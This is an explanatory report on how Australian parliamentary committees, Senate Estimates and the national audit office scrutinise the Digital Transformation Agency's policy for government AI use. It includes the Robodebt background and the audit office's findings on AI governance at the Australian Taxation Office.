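# Parliamentary and audit scrutiny of the Digital Transformation Agency's AI policy for the Australian Government

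## What does the government's AI policy require, and who can examine it?

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) wrote the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government, which sets the rules that Australian federal departments and agencies must follow when they use artificial intelligence in their own work. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September 2024, and a longer and more demanding version 2.0 replaced it on 15 December 2025. Two parliamentary committees, senators at budget hearings, the national audit office, academics and civil society groups have examined how agencies use AI. Some assessed whether the policy is well designed and others whether agencies comply with it, while the audit office assessed how well a single agency, the Australian Taxation Office, governed its AI. These questions can have different answers, because an agency can publish every document the policy requires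 and still have little control over its AI systems.

### Why the DTA wrote the rules

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) is in the Finance portfolio and has no regulatory powers. It describes itself as the government's adviser on strategies, policies and standards for digital investment, and on monitoring them (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). There was no Australian AI regulator to oversee agencies' use of AI. In *AI Transparency in Practice*, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) point out that Australia also has no statute on that use. General law applies, along with a collection of frameworks, standards and guidelines. The DTA policy is the only binding, AI-specific document among them that the three academics know of. An internal policy also needs no bill, so the government could instruct its own agencies without waiting for Parliament.

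The government had reason to act quickly, as dozens of federal AI projects were under way in 2023 with little regard to governance frameworks, according to Brookes in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, a news report on the policy's launch. In the introduction to version 1.1 of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2024), the DTA wrote that public trust in government AI was low, that agencies differed in how ready they were to manage it, and that public consultations had shown existing regulation to be unfit for AI's distinct risks. It called the policy a first step, to sit beside mandatory guardrails for the whole economy, which ministers were still working on. By June 2026, Luli Adeyemo, who heads the TechDiversity Foundation, wrote approvingly in *Australia's AI policy reaches its first milestone this week* (2026) that Australia had chosen to rely on existing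 frameworks and trust agencies to govern their own AI rather than wait for a single binding law. That choice makes the DTA policy more important than a first step would normally be.

### Version 1.1: a name and a statement

Both versions of the policy bind non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Corporate Commonwealth entities, such as the national science agency, CSIRO, are legally separate from it. The DTA encourages them to follow the policy, but they are not required to.

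The policy does not apply to the defence portfolio or to the "national intelligence community", as defined by a 2018 statute. The DTA's *Implementation* (2025), the chapter on scope in version 2.0 of the policy, lists seven agencies that belong entirely to that community, including the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate. Four more bodies, among them the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs, are included only for their intelligence work. The police therefore still appear among the agencies with a mandatory statement in the DTA's central register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements*. So do the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) and the departments that serve Parliament, which means that some of the institutions that scrutinise the policy must also follow it. Brookes noted that the exception removes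 dozens of entities, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways.

Version 1.1 gave agencies two main duties. Each agency had 90 days, until 30 November 2024, to name one or more accountable officials, senior people responsible for carrying out the policy. It then had until 28 February 2025 to publish a transparency statement on its approach to AI, which it must update at least once a year. The statement had to cover, among other things, how the agency complied with the policy, monitored its AI systems and protected the public from harm, according to iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI*. In its *Standard for AI transparency statements*, the DTA says it did not notify a small number of entities until 26 March 2025, almost a month after the February deadline.

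Accountable officials also had to tell the DTA about new high-risk uses. A risk matrix defined high risk, which ranged from moderate consequences rated almost certain to severe consequences rated unlikely but not rare. Version 1.1 contained little else about individual systems. Staff training was strongly recommended but not required, and an agency could comply without keeping a list of its AI uses.

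### Version 2.0: rules for each use of AI

The DTA published version 2.0 of the policy on 1 December 2025. It keeps the earlier duties and adds new ones, most of which apply to a "use case", meaning the use of an AI system for a particular task or objective. In early December 2026, most of the new duties had not started.

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Adopt a strategic position on AI and communicate it to staff | 15 June 2026 |
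| Name an accountable owner for each in-scope use case | 15 December 2026 |
| Create a register of in-scope use cases, then share it with the DTA every six months | 15 December 2026 |
| Train all staff in responsible AI use | 15 December 2026 |
| Set up processes for approving AI uses, reporting concerns and handling incidents | 15 December 2026 |
| Begin assessing new use cases | 15 December 2026 |
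| Decide which existing use cases are in scope and apply the policy to them | 30 April 2027 |

The DTA's *Strategy and oversight* requires an agency's strategic position to emphasise how the agency can identify and embrace the opportunities of AI. Agencies had to have this plan for adopting AI six months before they had to list the AI they already used. Adeyemo called this interval a runway for building up governance. Agencies' plans could also get ahead of their controls during that time, although the DTA urged them to act before the deadlines where practicable.

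Whether the heavier duties apply to a given use depends on a test in the DTA's *Appendix A* and the appendices that follow it. A use case is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria:

- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could do more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these.
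- Members of the public may deal directly with the AI, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review.
- The agency has designed the AI to use personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The DTA has directed agencies to treat the use as one of elevated risk.

The criterion on personal information is broad enough to cover a tool that summarises staff files, even if nobody expects the tool to do any harm. The DTA meant to exclude incidental uses such as grammar checkers, as well as early experiments that do not commit an agency to anything or put any person, private data or system at risk. An agency can register a general-purpose product such as Microsoft Copilot as one use case, in which case it must apply the actions that fit the product's highest level of risk, or it can treat each use separately.

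An in-scope use needs an impact assessment, which the agency starts at the design stage and must finish before the system goes live. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) provides a tool with twelve sections. The first four are a screening, where staff rate the inherent risks of the use. If every rating is low, an approving officer can end the assessment there. If any rating is medium or high, the team completes the other eight sections, which cover specific harms, the people affected and possible safeguards. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* also requires that a board or senior executive oversee any use with a high overall rating, and that the use be reviewed at least every 12 months after deployment.

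Agency staff do all of this rating themselves. An agency that decides to deploy a high-risk system must notify the DTA, but the DTA's *Standard for accountability* says the notice "is not intended to prevent agencies from adopting the use case". The DTA wants the information so that it can keep an overall view of high-risk uses and help develop ways to reduce the risk.

Under the same standard, the register includes a description of each use, its owner, the criteria that brought it into scope, its risk ratings before and after safeguards, and the date of the last assessment. Agencies can choose whether to publish their registers, and transparency statements need not list individual uses, so the most informative records that version 2.0 creates will mostly stay inside government.

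The DTA's *Preparedness and operations* also requires every agency to train all its staff in responsible AI use and to give staff and the public a way to report AI safety concerns.

### What happens to an agency that does not comply

Weatherall and colleagues found that neither the policy nor the transparency standard creates any consequence for an agency that ignores it. The courts are unlikely to enforce them either, because Australian judges have traditionally been reluctant to grant a remedy in judicial review when an agency has breached a policy rather than legislation. The DTA keeps the central list of transparency statements but does not validate or endorse what agencies write in them.

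Agencies must still comply with other laws. An AI system that breaches the Privacy Act is unlawful even if the agency has filled in its register. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to that Act will also require many agencies to describe their automated decision-making in their privacy policies. The DTA policy's own requirements are not statutory, and an agency that breaches only that policy realistically risks no more than embarrassment if the breach becomes known.

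### Who can find out, and what they can demand

A parliamentary inquiry can have the widest scope. A committee invites submissions, holds hearings, and generally has the power to summon witnesses and order the production of documents. Refusing can be contempt of Parliament, but ministers sometimes withhold material on the ground that disclosure would harm the public interest, and such disputes usually end in political bargaining. A committee can also question the design of the policy. The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (JCPAA), which examines public administration and the Auditor-General's reports, opened an inquiry into public sector AI on 12 September 2024, eleven days after version 1.1 took effect. The inquiry's remit included whether the existing laws and policies were fit for purpose. The committee could also draw on answers to 14 questions about emerging technologies that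 it had sent to public bodies during an earlier inquiry into government financial statements, as it recounts in *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*. A committee cannot change the policy or make the government accept a recommendation. The Senate expects a reply to its committees' reports within three months, but governments often miss that deadline.

Senate Estimates is narrower and quicker. At public hearings, usually held three times a year, senators question ministers and officials about anything that bears on an agency's spending or operations. An official who does not have the answer can take the question "on notice" and reply in writing. The format suits factual questions, such as how many agencies have missed a deadline or which systems an agency has reported as high-risk. It is less useful for debating policy, because officials need not give opinions on the merits of government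 policy. Senators can embarrass an agency at Estimates but cannot order it to do anything, and ministers can resist disclosure on the same public interest grounds.

A performance audit is the most thorough way to examine a single agency. The Auditor-General, supported by the ANAO, chooses what to audit, and no minister can direct the choice. Under the Auditor-General Act 1997, auditors can demand documents, take evidence under oath and enter government premises, and refusing a demand for information is an offence. They can therefore read registers, risk assessments and internal emails that outsiders never see, whereas Weatherall and colleagues studied only what agencies had put on their websites. But an audit tests how well an agency administers something and takes the government's policy as given, so it is poorly suited to judging whether the DTA wrote good rules. Each audit also covers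 few agencies. The audited agency comments on the draft report and may reject a recommendation, and the Auditor-General cannot overrule it.

Parliament as a whole could turn any of these recommendations into law, but that takes a majority in both houses. The JCPAA evidently thought the existing arrangements were insufficient. In a media release, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, it called for a permanent statutory committee on AI to give Parliament "fully effective oversight".

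### Robodebt and automated decisions

Much of the Australian concern about computers in government goes back to Robodebt, an automated programme that used no AI. The federal government ran it from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The programme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months of work and received benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns that person $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those with no earnings, so an honest claim looks like an overpayment. The person then had to disprove the debt. In a 2019 Federal Court case, the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no proper legal basis. In 2021, when approving a class action settlement, a judge of the same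 court found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt is an example of automated decision-making (ADM), the use of computer systems, with or without AI, to make all or part of an administrative decision. The Attorney-General's Department says in *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) that most federal ADM systems are fairly simple and apply fixed rules, for example to calculate a payment from a formula in legislation. The department counted 46 Acts that authorise ADM, with safeguards that vary between Acts.

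A Royal Commission, the most powerful form of public inquiry in Australia, reported on the scheme in 2023 and made two recommendations about ADM. Recommendation 17.1 was that the government consider legislating for a consistent legal framework. Where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to inspect the business rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness, bias and usability. The government undertook only to consider law reform and such a body. In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework, while the existing provisions stayed in force.

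The DTA policy covers AI whether or not the AI makes decisions. It uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which requires that a system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The policy would therefore cover a machine-learning tool that helped to assess welfare claims, but probably not a new Robodebt that used the same fixed arithmetic as the original.

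## What did parliamentary committees find, and how did the government answer?

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reported in November 2024, when the DTA policy was less than three months old. Most of the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) concern the wider economy, from copyright to data centres. The first was for a dedicated Act to regulate high-risk uses of AI. Recommendations 11 and 12 are the most relevant to government because they deal with automated decisions, the problem that Robodebt exposed.

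### The Select Committee on automated decisions

The senators could not establish how much of its decision-making the federal government automates. *Automated decision-making*, the fifth chapter of the Parliament of Australia's report, records that the Attorney-General's Department had not comprehensively audited automated decision-making across the Commonwealth, even though it was developing the legal framework for it. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, asked for more clarity about which government decisions involved AI or automation, and thought that only humans should make some of them.

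Witnesses broadly agreed that people should know when a computer has helped to decide their case, but disagreed about what else they should be told. The Law Council wanted an intelligible account of the data that trained the system, the rules it followed and the steps taken against bias. Simon Bush, who heads an association of technology companies, thought it unfair to make developers share algorithms that had cost them tens of billions of dollars. The NSW Council for Civil Liberties accepted that companies have an interest in keeping their models private, but argued that government agencies should meet a higher standard. An agency that buys its AI from one of those companies would struggle to do so, because it cannot explain a model that the supplier keeps private.

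The senators also received conflicting views on bias. Anton van den Hengel, an AI professor in Adelaide, said that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct than a human's. The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a national research centre, was less hopeful, because even the largest technology companies had struggled to control bias in their systems' output. Deakin Law School added that a flawed system treats everyone in the same position alike, so a wrong that might have affected a few people becomes systemic.

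Many witnesses wanted a "human in the loop", meaning a person involved in the decision. Peter Leonard of the Law Council proposed a stricter version, in which agencies would have to show that an automated system was at least as reliable as the humans it replaced, and the people checking it would need the skill to judge its output. ADM+S pointed to Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions, which requires human review of certain high-risk government decisions. The directive applies whether or not the automation involves AI, so it could cover fixed arithmetic like Robodebt's.

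In recommendation 11, the committee asked the government to implement the proposals on automated decisions from a review of the Privacy Act. The most important, Proposal 19.3, would let people request meaningful information about how an agency or company reached a substantially automated decision with a significant effect on them. In recommendation 12, the committee asked the government to implement the Robodebt Royal Commission's two proposals, for a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor automated decisions.

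The committee overstated its case when it wrote that AI was subject to no transparency requirements, and that automated decision-making systems therefore generally operate as "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can see. The DTA policy already required transparency statements, although the first were not yet due and the statements would not explain individual decisions. Most federal systems also apply fixed rules that an official can read, as Robodebt did.

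The senators' survey of existing policy in that chapter cited the interim guidance of July 2023, in which the DTA told staff that generative AI must not be the final decision-maker on government advice or services. They did not discuss the binding policy that had since taken effect. In the chapter, they criticised the law on automated decisions but did not assess the quality of the DTA's rules for AI.

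### The government's reply of March 2026

The government took 16 months to reply. Its response (Australian Government, 2026) did not accept or reject any of the 13 recommendations individually. It grouped them by theme and listed the relevant ones at the start of each part. It treated the additional comments from the Greens and independent senator David Pocock the same way. Senators from the Coalition, the conservative opposition, had commented on all 13 recommendations without proposing alternatives.

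The government in effect rejected recommendation 1. Ministers wrote that established laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and other matters would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks. They also committed $29.8 million over four years to an Australian AI Safety Institute, which will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators but will not be a regulator itself.

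The government appears to have retreated on recommendation 11. It had agreed to Proposal 19.3 in September 2023, as the Select Committee noted in its report, but by March 2026 the government was "considering this proposal" as part of its work on automated decisions.

A weaker measure, the Privacy Act duty, will take effect first, on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests, and what kinds of personal information they use to make them. Someone whose claim an agency has refused could learn that the agency automates such decisions and what kinds of data it uses, but the duty does not entitle them to an explanation of the refusal.

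The Australian Government responded to recommendation 12 by reporting that it had accepted both Robodebt recommendations and that the Attorney-General's Department was still developing the legal framework. Public consultation had closed more than a year earlier, in January 2025. The framework will apply to automated decisions whatever the technology, so it should cover the simple systems that the DTA policy misses. The response gives no date for a bill and does not mention the monitoring body. By accepting the recommendations, the government also committed to less than it seems, because the Royal Commission had asked it only to consider these reforms.

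The DTA policy is missing from the response too. The DTA itself appears only in a list of agencies consulted, although version 2.0 of the policy had taken effect three months earlier and was probably the best evidence ministers had that they were governing their own AI. In the passages on the public service, ministers wrote instead about adoption, including GovAI, a central service on which agencies can build AI tools, and GovAI Chat, an assistant for public servants. They mentioned that the Australian Electoral Commission publishes an AI transparency statement, but not that the DTA policy requires one.

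### What agencies told the audit committee

The inquiry by the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (JCPAA) was much closer to the DTA's responsibilities. It arose from an ANAO finding that 36 Commonwealth entities had reported adopting AI or other emerging technologies by mid-2023, most without a supporting policy or governance framework. According to the *Introduction* to the JCPAA's report, the committee then sought out entities using AI, with help from the ANAO and the DTA, and put its 14 questions to them.

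Of the 40 entities that replied, 24 were using generative AI. Three of the 24 used ChatGPT alongside or instead of Microsoft Copilot. Seven of the 40 had blocked or restricted public generative AI tools on their networks, and eight had developed some or all of their AI in-house. The committee had sought out entities that used AI, so the proportion using generative AI cannot be generalised to the whole government.

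The submissions showed that agencies used AI in varied ways. The Department of Finance used it to take minutes and to turn public documents into an easy-to-read format. Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, used it to extract information from forms, which staff then compared with the originals. The Department of Home Affairs had systems that predicted risk in the visa programme and matched travellers' faces to their documents at the border. An error in a visa prediction is more serious than one in a set of minutes because it could affect where somebody is allowed to live.

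At the hearing, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office handles complaints about federal agencies, wanted agencies to consider what could go wrong, and the cost of correcting it, before letting AI make decisions (Dudley-Nicholson, *Govt agencies urged to consider the cost of AI failures*). The Ombudsman's written submission gave the example of an AI system trained on a mistaken understanding of the law, which could make a very large number of wrong decisions that staff would then have to find and reverse.

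### The Copilot trial and AI inside other products

The DTA gave the committee its results from a government trial, held from January to June 2024, of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Teams and other office software. Among the participants surveyed, 69 per cent agreed that Copilot made them faster, 61 per cent that it improved their work, and 40 per cent that it freed time for higher-level tasks. Only a third used it daily. The benefits were self-reported, and the DTA described the main finding as a "perceived improvement" in efficiency and quality.

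Training seemed to make people more confident with Copilot. Three-quarters of those who had received at least three forms of training felt confident with it, compared with 47 per cent of those who had received one. Some of that gap may be because enthusiasts sought out more training.

The trial found that Copilot could make existing weaknesses in data security worse. Staff were unsure when to disclose that they had used it and whether freedom of information law covered verbatim, AI-generated meeting transcripts. The DTA did not endorse buying Copilot and left each agency to decide whether it was worth the money. The DTA presented its new AI policy to the committee as part of its response to the trial.

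Chris Fechner, the DTA's chief executive, also used Copilot to illustrate a supply chain risk. Microsoft sells the product, but the underlying model comes from OpenAI. Fechner told the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit that the government could see that the two companies had a contract, but not the controls around it. In other cases, a supplier might use someone else's AI without telling the government. The National Archives made the related point that vendors were adding AI to systems agencies already used.

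This is awkward for a policy built on registers and impact assessments, because an agency cannot assess AI that it does not know it has. According to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief prepared for a May 2026 budget hearing, the government has since required suppliers on several of its purchasing panels to disclose whether they plan to use AI in delivering a service. The DTA has also published model contract clauses on AI. Both measures depend on suppliers knowing, and admitting, what AI their products contain.

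### The union's survey

The Community and Public Sector Union surveyed public servants in 60 agencies between August and October 2024. Of the respondents, 92 per cent had received no training in using AI at work, and only 16 per cent felt equipped to use it. More than 40 per cent knew of AI use in their workplace, according to IDM's *From the Border to the Sea, Govt. AI Uptake Revealed*.

The headline number needs some care because the union was campaigning for limits on AI in recruitment and administrative decisions, and the committee reported the percentages without a sample size. Only 12 per cent of respondents used AI in their work, so many of those without training may not have needed it yet. But only 8 per cent had any training, so at least a third of the AI users had none, even if everyone with training used AI.

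The DTA told the committee that it had developed a basic training module and did not then intend to develop further AI-specific or role-based training. More than 19,000 public servants completed the basic course between July 2025 and March 2026, before the compulsory training in version 2.0.

### What the audit committee recommended

The committee published its findings in February 2025 as *Report 510*, titled "Proceed with caution". Its chair, Linda Burney, wrote in the Parliament of Australia's *Chair's foreword* of a "very grave concern" that AI would soon outpace the government's ability to govern it. Campbell (2025) recounts in *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report* that the chapter on existing frameworks included a complaint from ADM+S that the DTA policy was "extraordinarily limited in what it requires".

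The committee made four recommendations, set out in the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*:

- The Australian Public Service Commission should add questions on AI to its annual staff census, covering which tools people use, for what tasks, with what training, and how well they understand the risks.
- Within 12 months the government should convene a working group to consider a standalone AI law, mandatory rules for the public service, compulsory training, common definitions, changes to the Archives Act and cooperation with other countries. It should also consider who would enforce the rules, a ban on using AI for surveillance of staff, and limits on AI's part in decisions.
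- Parliament should have a permanent joint committee on AI, created by statute.
- The DTA and other agencies should clearly define all AI systems in their guidance, and write separate guidance for each kind.

The joint committee was the boldest of these ideas. It would have reported to Parliament every year on AI across federal agencies and automatically received every bill on AI. It would also have had to approve any new or amended rules and guidelines on public sector AI. Had it existed in 2025, the DTA would have needed its consent to issue version 2.0. No existing form of scrutiny gives Parliament that power over the policy. The approval requirement would also have slowed every update and made members of Parliament partly responsible for rules they are supposed to scrutinise.

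In mid-December 2025, ten months after the report, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit's *Government Response* page still listed no reply. By then, version 2.0 of the policy had introduced some of what the committee wanted, including compulsory training and more mandatory governance, but these requirements did not have the force of law. The DTA kept a single broad definition of AI for the policy, but it had separate guidance on public generative AI tools and was preparing extra controls for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy.

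### Senate Estimates

On 25 February 2025, three days before most agencies had to publish their first transparency statements, senators questioned the DTA about generative AI guidelines and transparency standards, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee's *Additional Estimates 2024–25* (2025). The report's summary of that day lists only one other DTA topic, the selection of sellers for a government technology marketplace.

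The opposition also pursued transparency outside the hearings. In *Labor’s Secrecy Culture Extends to AI*, published in October 2025, shadow ministers Hawke and Paterson (2025) accused agencies of failing to follow the government's own disclosure rules.

By early 2026, scrutiny had widened to include the government's plan for spreading AI through the public service. The Department of Finance recorded six written questions dated 29 January 2026, covering the plan, its new AI division, chief AI officers, trust initiatives, productivity gains and communications. It had answered all six by May. The briefs that officials took into the hearings indicate what they were prepared to tell senators, but don't record what they said.

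In the May brief, the Department of Finance listed the update of the DTA policy as "completed" because the DTA had published version 2.0 and its assessment tool. Most of the new duties on agencies had not yet begun, so the listing would have been a good subject for a question.

The brief also sets out how the government divided the $225.2 million it had committed to the plan over four years. About $166 million was for GovAI and its chat assistant. The DTA received $7.7 million, or 3 per cent, to strengthen AI governance and set up an AI Review Committee. Some of the other money pays for training and secure systems, so 3 per cent understates spending on safety, but most of the plan is about getting public servants to use AI.

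Each non-corporate entity also had to appoint a chief AI officer by 30 June 2026 to drive adoption, while its accountable official remained in charge of governance. Just over five weeks before the deadline, 37 of the 104 entities had appointed one.

The AI Review Committee is the part of the plan closest to the monitoring body that the Royal Commission had in mind. The Department of Finance's *AI in Government* (2026), a brief for the February hearings, describes a panel of experts from across the public service that would advise on high-risk uses and could look more deeply into emerging risks. The DTA would run the panel, whose advice would not be binding. The Royal Commission's version would have audited automated decisions, whether or not they used AI. In May the department expected the panel to meet for the first time in late June 2026.

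## What did the Auditor-General find at the Australian Taxation Office?

On 24 February 2025 the Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, presented Parliament with the first in a new series of audits on how agencies govern their AI. In her foreword to the ANAO's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), she explained that the ANAO chose the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) because it uses technology extensively to run the tax and superannuation systems. Her office was still building the skills to test how AI tools work in practice, so it started with governance. The auditors examined whether the ATO had good controls over its AI and did not set out to test whether the models' predictions were right.

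### What the ATO uses AI for

On 14 May 2024 the ATO had 43 AI models in production, all built in-house. Most are used to detect signs that a taxpayer's claims break the rules, or to examine how tax agents influence their clients' affairs. One predicts whether a property sold in the previous week was the owner's main home, which can exempt it from capital gains tax. Several assess deductions for work-related expenses using nearest neighbour analysis, which compares a person's claims with those of similar taxpayers and assumes that the average person complies. The ATO had good reason to automate some of this work, because it estimated that incorrect claims for work expenses accounted for $3.6 billion of lost tax in 2021–22 and it had too few staff to audit more of them by hand.

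The ATO told the ANAO that none of the 43 models makes a fully automated decision, but that 13 trigger automated actions. Eleven of the 13 send "nudges", such as a prompt to someone whose expenses look unusual as they fill in their return. Seven select cases for compliance action. Some can block people from using self-service, so they have to phone. In its public reply to the audit, the ATO (2025) wrote that a human always makes decisions that adversely affect taxpayers. It had earlier made a broader claim to a parliamentary inquiry, that humans make every decision affecting its clients, although someone locked out of self-service might well think a computer had made a decision about them.

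ATO staff could also use eight publicly available generative AI tools as of 18 June 2024, including ChatGPT Team and Microsoft Copilot. The ATO's policy allowed approval only where the risk of harm was low, and the ATO rated that risk itself. More than 2,000 staff were using approved tools. By December 2024 the ATO knew of six breaches of the policy, all reported by the officers who committed them, so the true number may be higher.

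### How the auditors tested the ATO

The audit had three criteria, each framed as a question:

- Did the ATO have effective governance arrangements for adopting AI?
- Did it have effective arrangements for designing, developing and deploying its models?
- Was it effectively monitoring, evaluating and reporting on its adoption of AI?

The auditors compared the ATO's practice with its own rules and with outside benchmarks, including Australia's AI Ethics Principles and an international standard for managing AI. They read emails and other records, met ATO officers and people outside the agency, went through systems with staff and considered contributions from the public. They looked most closely at the work-expense models and at the 14 models the ATO deployed between 1 July 2023 and 14 May 2024. The audit cost about $893,000, so the ANAO seems unlikely to do the same for every agency.

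The ANAO rated the ATO "partly effective" on all three questions and overall. This is the second-lowest of the four grades that ANAO performance audits generally use (effective, largely effective, partly effective and not effective), and an agency gets it when it has some useful arrangements but also serious gaps. The ANAO also wrote that the ATO "lacks effective arrangements" for designing, deploying and monitoring its models, which sounds harsher than the grade.

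### Governance: an incomplete list

The ATO had no central inventory of its AI and did not know all the ways it was using it. In September 2024 it told the auditors that it had no uses beyond those it had already described. A month later it told the JCPAA that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. It was probably not hiding this from the auditors, since it volunteered the information to Parliament. The ATO had since retired the original models, but in January 2025 it told the auditors that it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data.

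The ATO had spent two years writing a strategy for automation and AI, which a committee endorsed in October 2022 without a plan for carrying it out. Responsibility for individual models was often unclear. The ATO rated two organisation-wide risks, failing to get value from data and misusing it, as higher than it was willing to tolerate. It expected to bring both within tolerance by the end of its next data strategy, planned for 2029. A panel it set up in 2021 to resolve difficult questions of data ethics had not met by April 2024.

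The ATO had made some progress. It adopted a policy on public generative AI tools in December 2023, set up an AI governance team the next month, and in September 2024 created a committee to oversee data and analytics.

### Building and monitoring the models

The ATO had clearly defined the business problem for 12 of its 14 newest models, and the business area had approved all 14 before deployment. But the ATO could not show that it had assessed any of them for bias and fairness during development, or that the people who would use them had formally tested them.

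Officers had also signed checklists stating that colleagues had "reviewed and accepted" all 33 design documents for these models, but the ANAO found no evidence of approval for 15 of them. The ATO replied that staff might have recorded some updates elsewhere. For two models, the ATO had not separated the people who built the software from those who put it into production. This separation is a basic safeguard against mistakes and tampering.

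The ATO develops and runs its models on a cloud platform that can draw on sensitive data, and the platform had security gaps. The ATO had authorised the platform on condition that staff confirm its security controls worked. The platform had been running in the cloud since December 2022, but staff had not finished those checks by June 2024. The ATO also went two years without reviewing its cloud provider's security reports.

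After deployment, the ATO did little to find out whether the models worked. It had technical performance measures for only one of the 14, and no evidence that it tracked the effect of any of them on results such as revenue or staff time. It also did not monitor them for fairness. The ATO said that technical measures were difficult to develop for ten of the models because these look for patterns in data without labelled examples of right answers. All 14 had been running for less than a year, which was early for a full evaluation, but the ATO could already have started monitoring them. A model can become less accurate when taxpayers' behaviour changes.

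### The missing ethics assessments

The ATO's own data ethics framework has been mandatory since January 2022 for new projects and for new or significantly changed uses of data. Staff begin with a short threshold assessment. If it shows the work needs closer examination, they complete an impact assessment against six principles, including acting in the public interest, explaining clearly and keeping humans in charge.

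In August 2024, 32 of the 43 models had no completed data ethics assessment. This figure, which the ANAO listed among its key facts as 74 per cent, is not the rate at which the ATO broke its rule, because the rule did not cover models that were already running in January 2022 and had not changed much since. Twenty-two of the 43 were new, and 12 of those had no assessment. The ATO accepted that two older models had changed significantly, and neither had an assessment. By the ATO's own reading, it had missed 14 of 24 required assessments, or 58 per cent.

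The auditors thought that reading was too generous, because ATO guidance counted any change or update to a model or its data as significant. If all the older models had changed in that sense, all 32 missing assessments would be breaches. The 11 models with an assessment may not have received much attention either. A single assessment covered ten of them, and staff had stopped at the threshold stage after deciding they did not need to go further.

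The ATO did not complete a data ethics assessment of its work-expense models until December 2024, when the audit was nearly over. The main model went live in August 2021, before such assessments became mandatory, but the ANAO concluded that the ATO should still have assessed the group. In December 2023 and February 2024, the ATO's data ethics team asked its data scientists for an update on a related assessment of the models. The data scientists, who worked in the same division, did not respond. In the December 2024 assessment, the ATO concluded that the models were lawful, but it had not sought legal advice on them.

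A model that treats the average as compliant may flag the return of someone whose work expenses are unusually high but genuine, and that person then has to find receipts and answer an officer's questions. If the model flags one group too often, its members bear more of that burden. An ethics assessment is one of the few points at which staff must check for this. The ATO did examine two possible biases in its main work-expense model. It found that men were overrepresented in audits and attributed this to their larger claims. It also examined whether the model was more likely to select people who prepare their own returns than those who use an agent, but did not say whether this was a problem.

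Two of the ATO's work-expense models probably were not sending many blameless people to audit. As of July 2024, officers had adjusted at least one claim in 97.86 per cent of the closed cases from one model and in 99.60 per cent of those from the other, which targets high-risk people who prepare their own returns. However, these figures cover only the people the models selected. A model that is right about nearly everyone it selects can still be unfair if it overlooks equally bad claims from another group.

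### Seven recommendations

In plain terms, the ANAO recommended that the ATO:

1. run its automation and AI strategy according to its normal rules for projects;
2. define and communicate who is responsible for AI, both across the organisation and for each model;
3. review the risk that it will misuse data and analytics, and add controls for AI;
4. set requirements for reproducing and auditing AI results, build its ethics framework into other processes, complete the assessments for models in production, and check that staff follow the framework;
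5. write and apply policies for designing, building, deploying and checking models;
6. measure whether its automation and AI strategy is working;
7. keep records good enough to make its use of AI transparent and accountable.

The ATO agreed to all seven recommendations. Most of its replies repeat the recommendation in slightly different words. Its reply to the fourth is vaguer. There the ATO promised better arrangements but didn't mention the outstanding assessments. Its public statement gives no deadlines. The ATO did have dates for some related work, expecting to finish a register of its models by March 2025, an AI policy and risk guidance by December 2025, and a system for monitoring its models by December 2026. It had originally planned to deliver the policy and guidance in 2024.

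The ANAO listed ten improvements that it saw during the audit, including the new committee and the late assessment of the work-expense models, but did not seek assurance that the ATO had implemented them properly. Later financial audits provide indirect evidence on one weakness behind the fifth recommendation, poor control over software changes, which financial auditors had already rated a significant problem across the ATO's IT. The ANAO's *Audits of the Financial Statements of Australian Government Entities* (2025) records that the ANAO had replaced that finding with two moderate ones after the ATO strengthened its controls. By June 2026 the ANAO had reduced one of those to minor. This suggests that the ATO acts on audit findings, although these concerned its IT systems generally and not its AI models.

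### How much this reveals about the DTA policy

Most of the evidence predates the DTA policy, and the ANAO presented its report four days before the first transparency statements were due. The auditors could confirm that the ATO had named its Chief Data Officer as accountable official on time, in November 2024, but they could not judge whether the policy had changed how the ATO works.

The audit also covered only one agency. The ATO told the auditors that it was a leader in data governance within the public service. If that is right, smaller agencies may well have weaker governance, but they may also have far less AI to govern.

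The findings show what problems an AI policy would have to fix. Many of the ATO's models use personal information, so version 2.0 of the policy would probably require the ATO to register and assess them. But the ATO already had a compulsory ethics assessment, and for more than two years staff often skipped it and nobody checked. Version 2.0 also relies on self-assessment, so it could fail in the same way.

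### The ANAO's other work on AI

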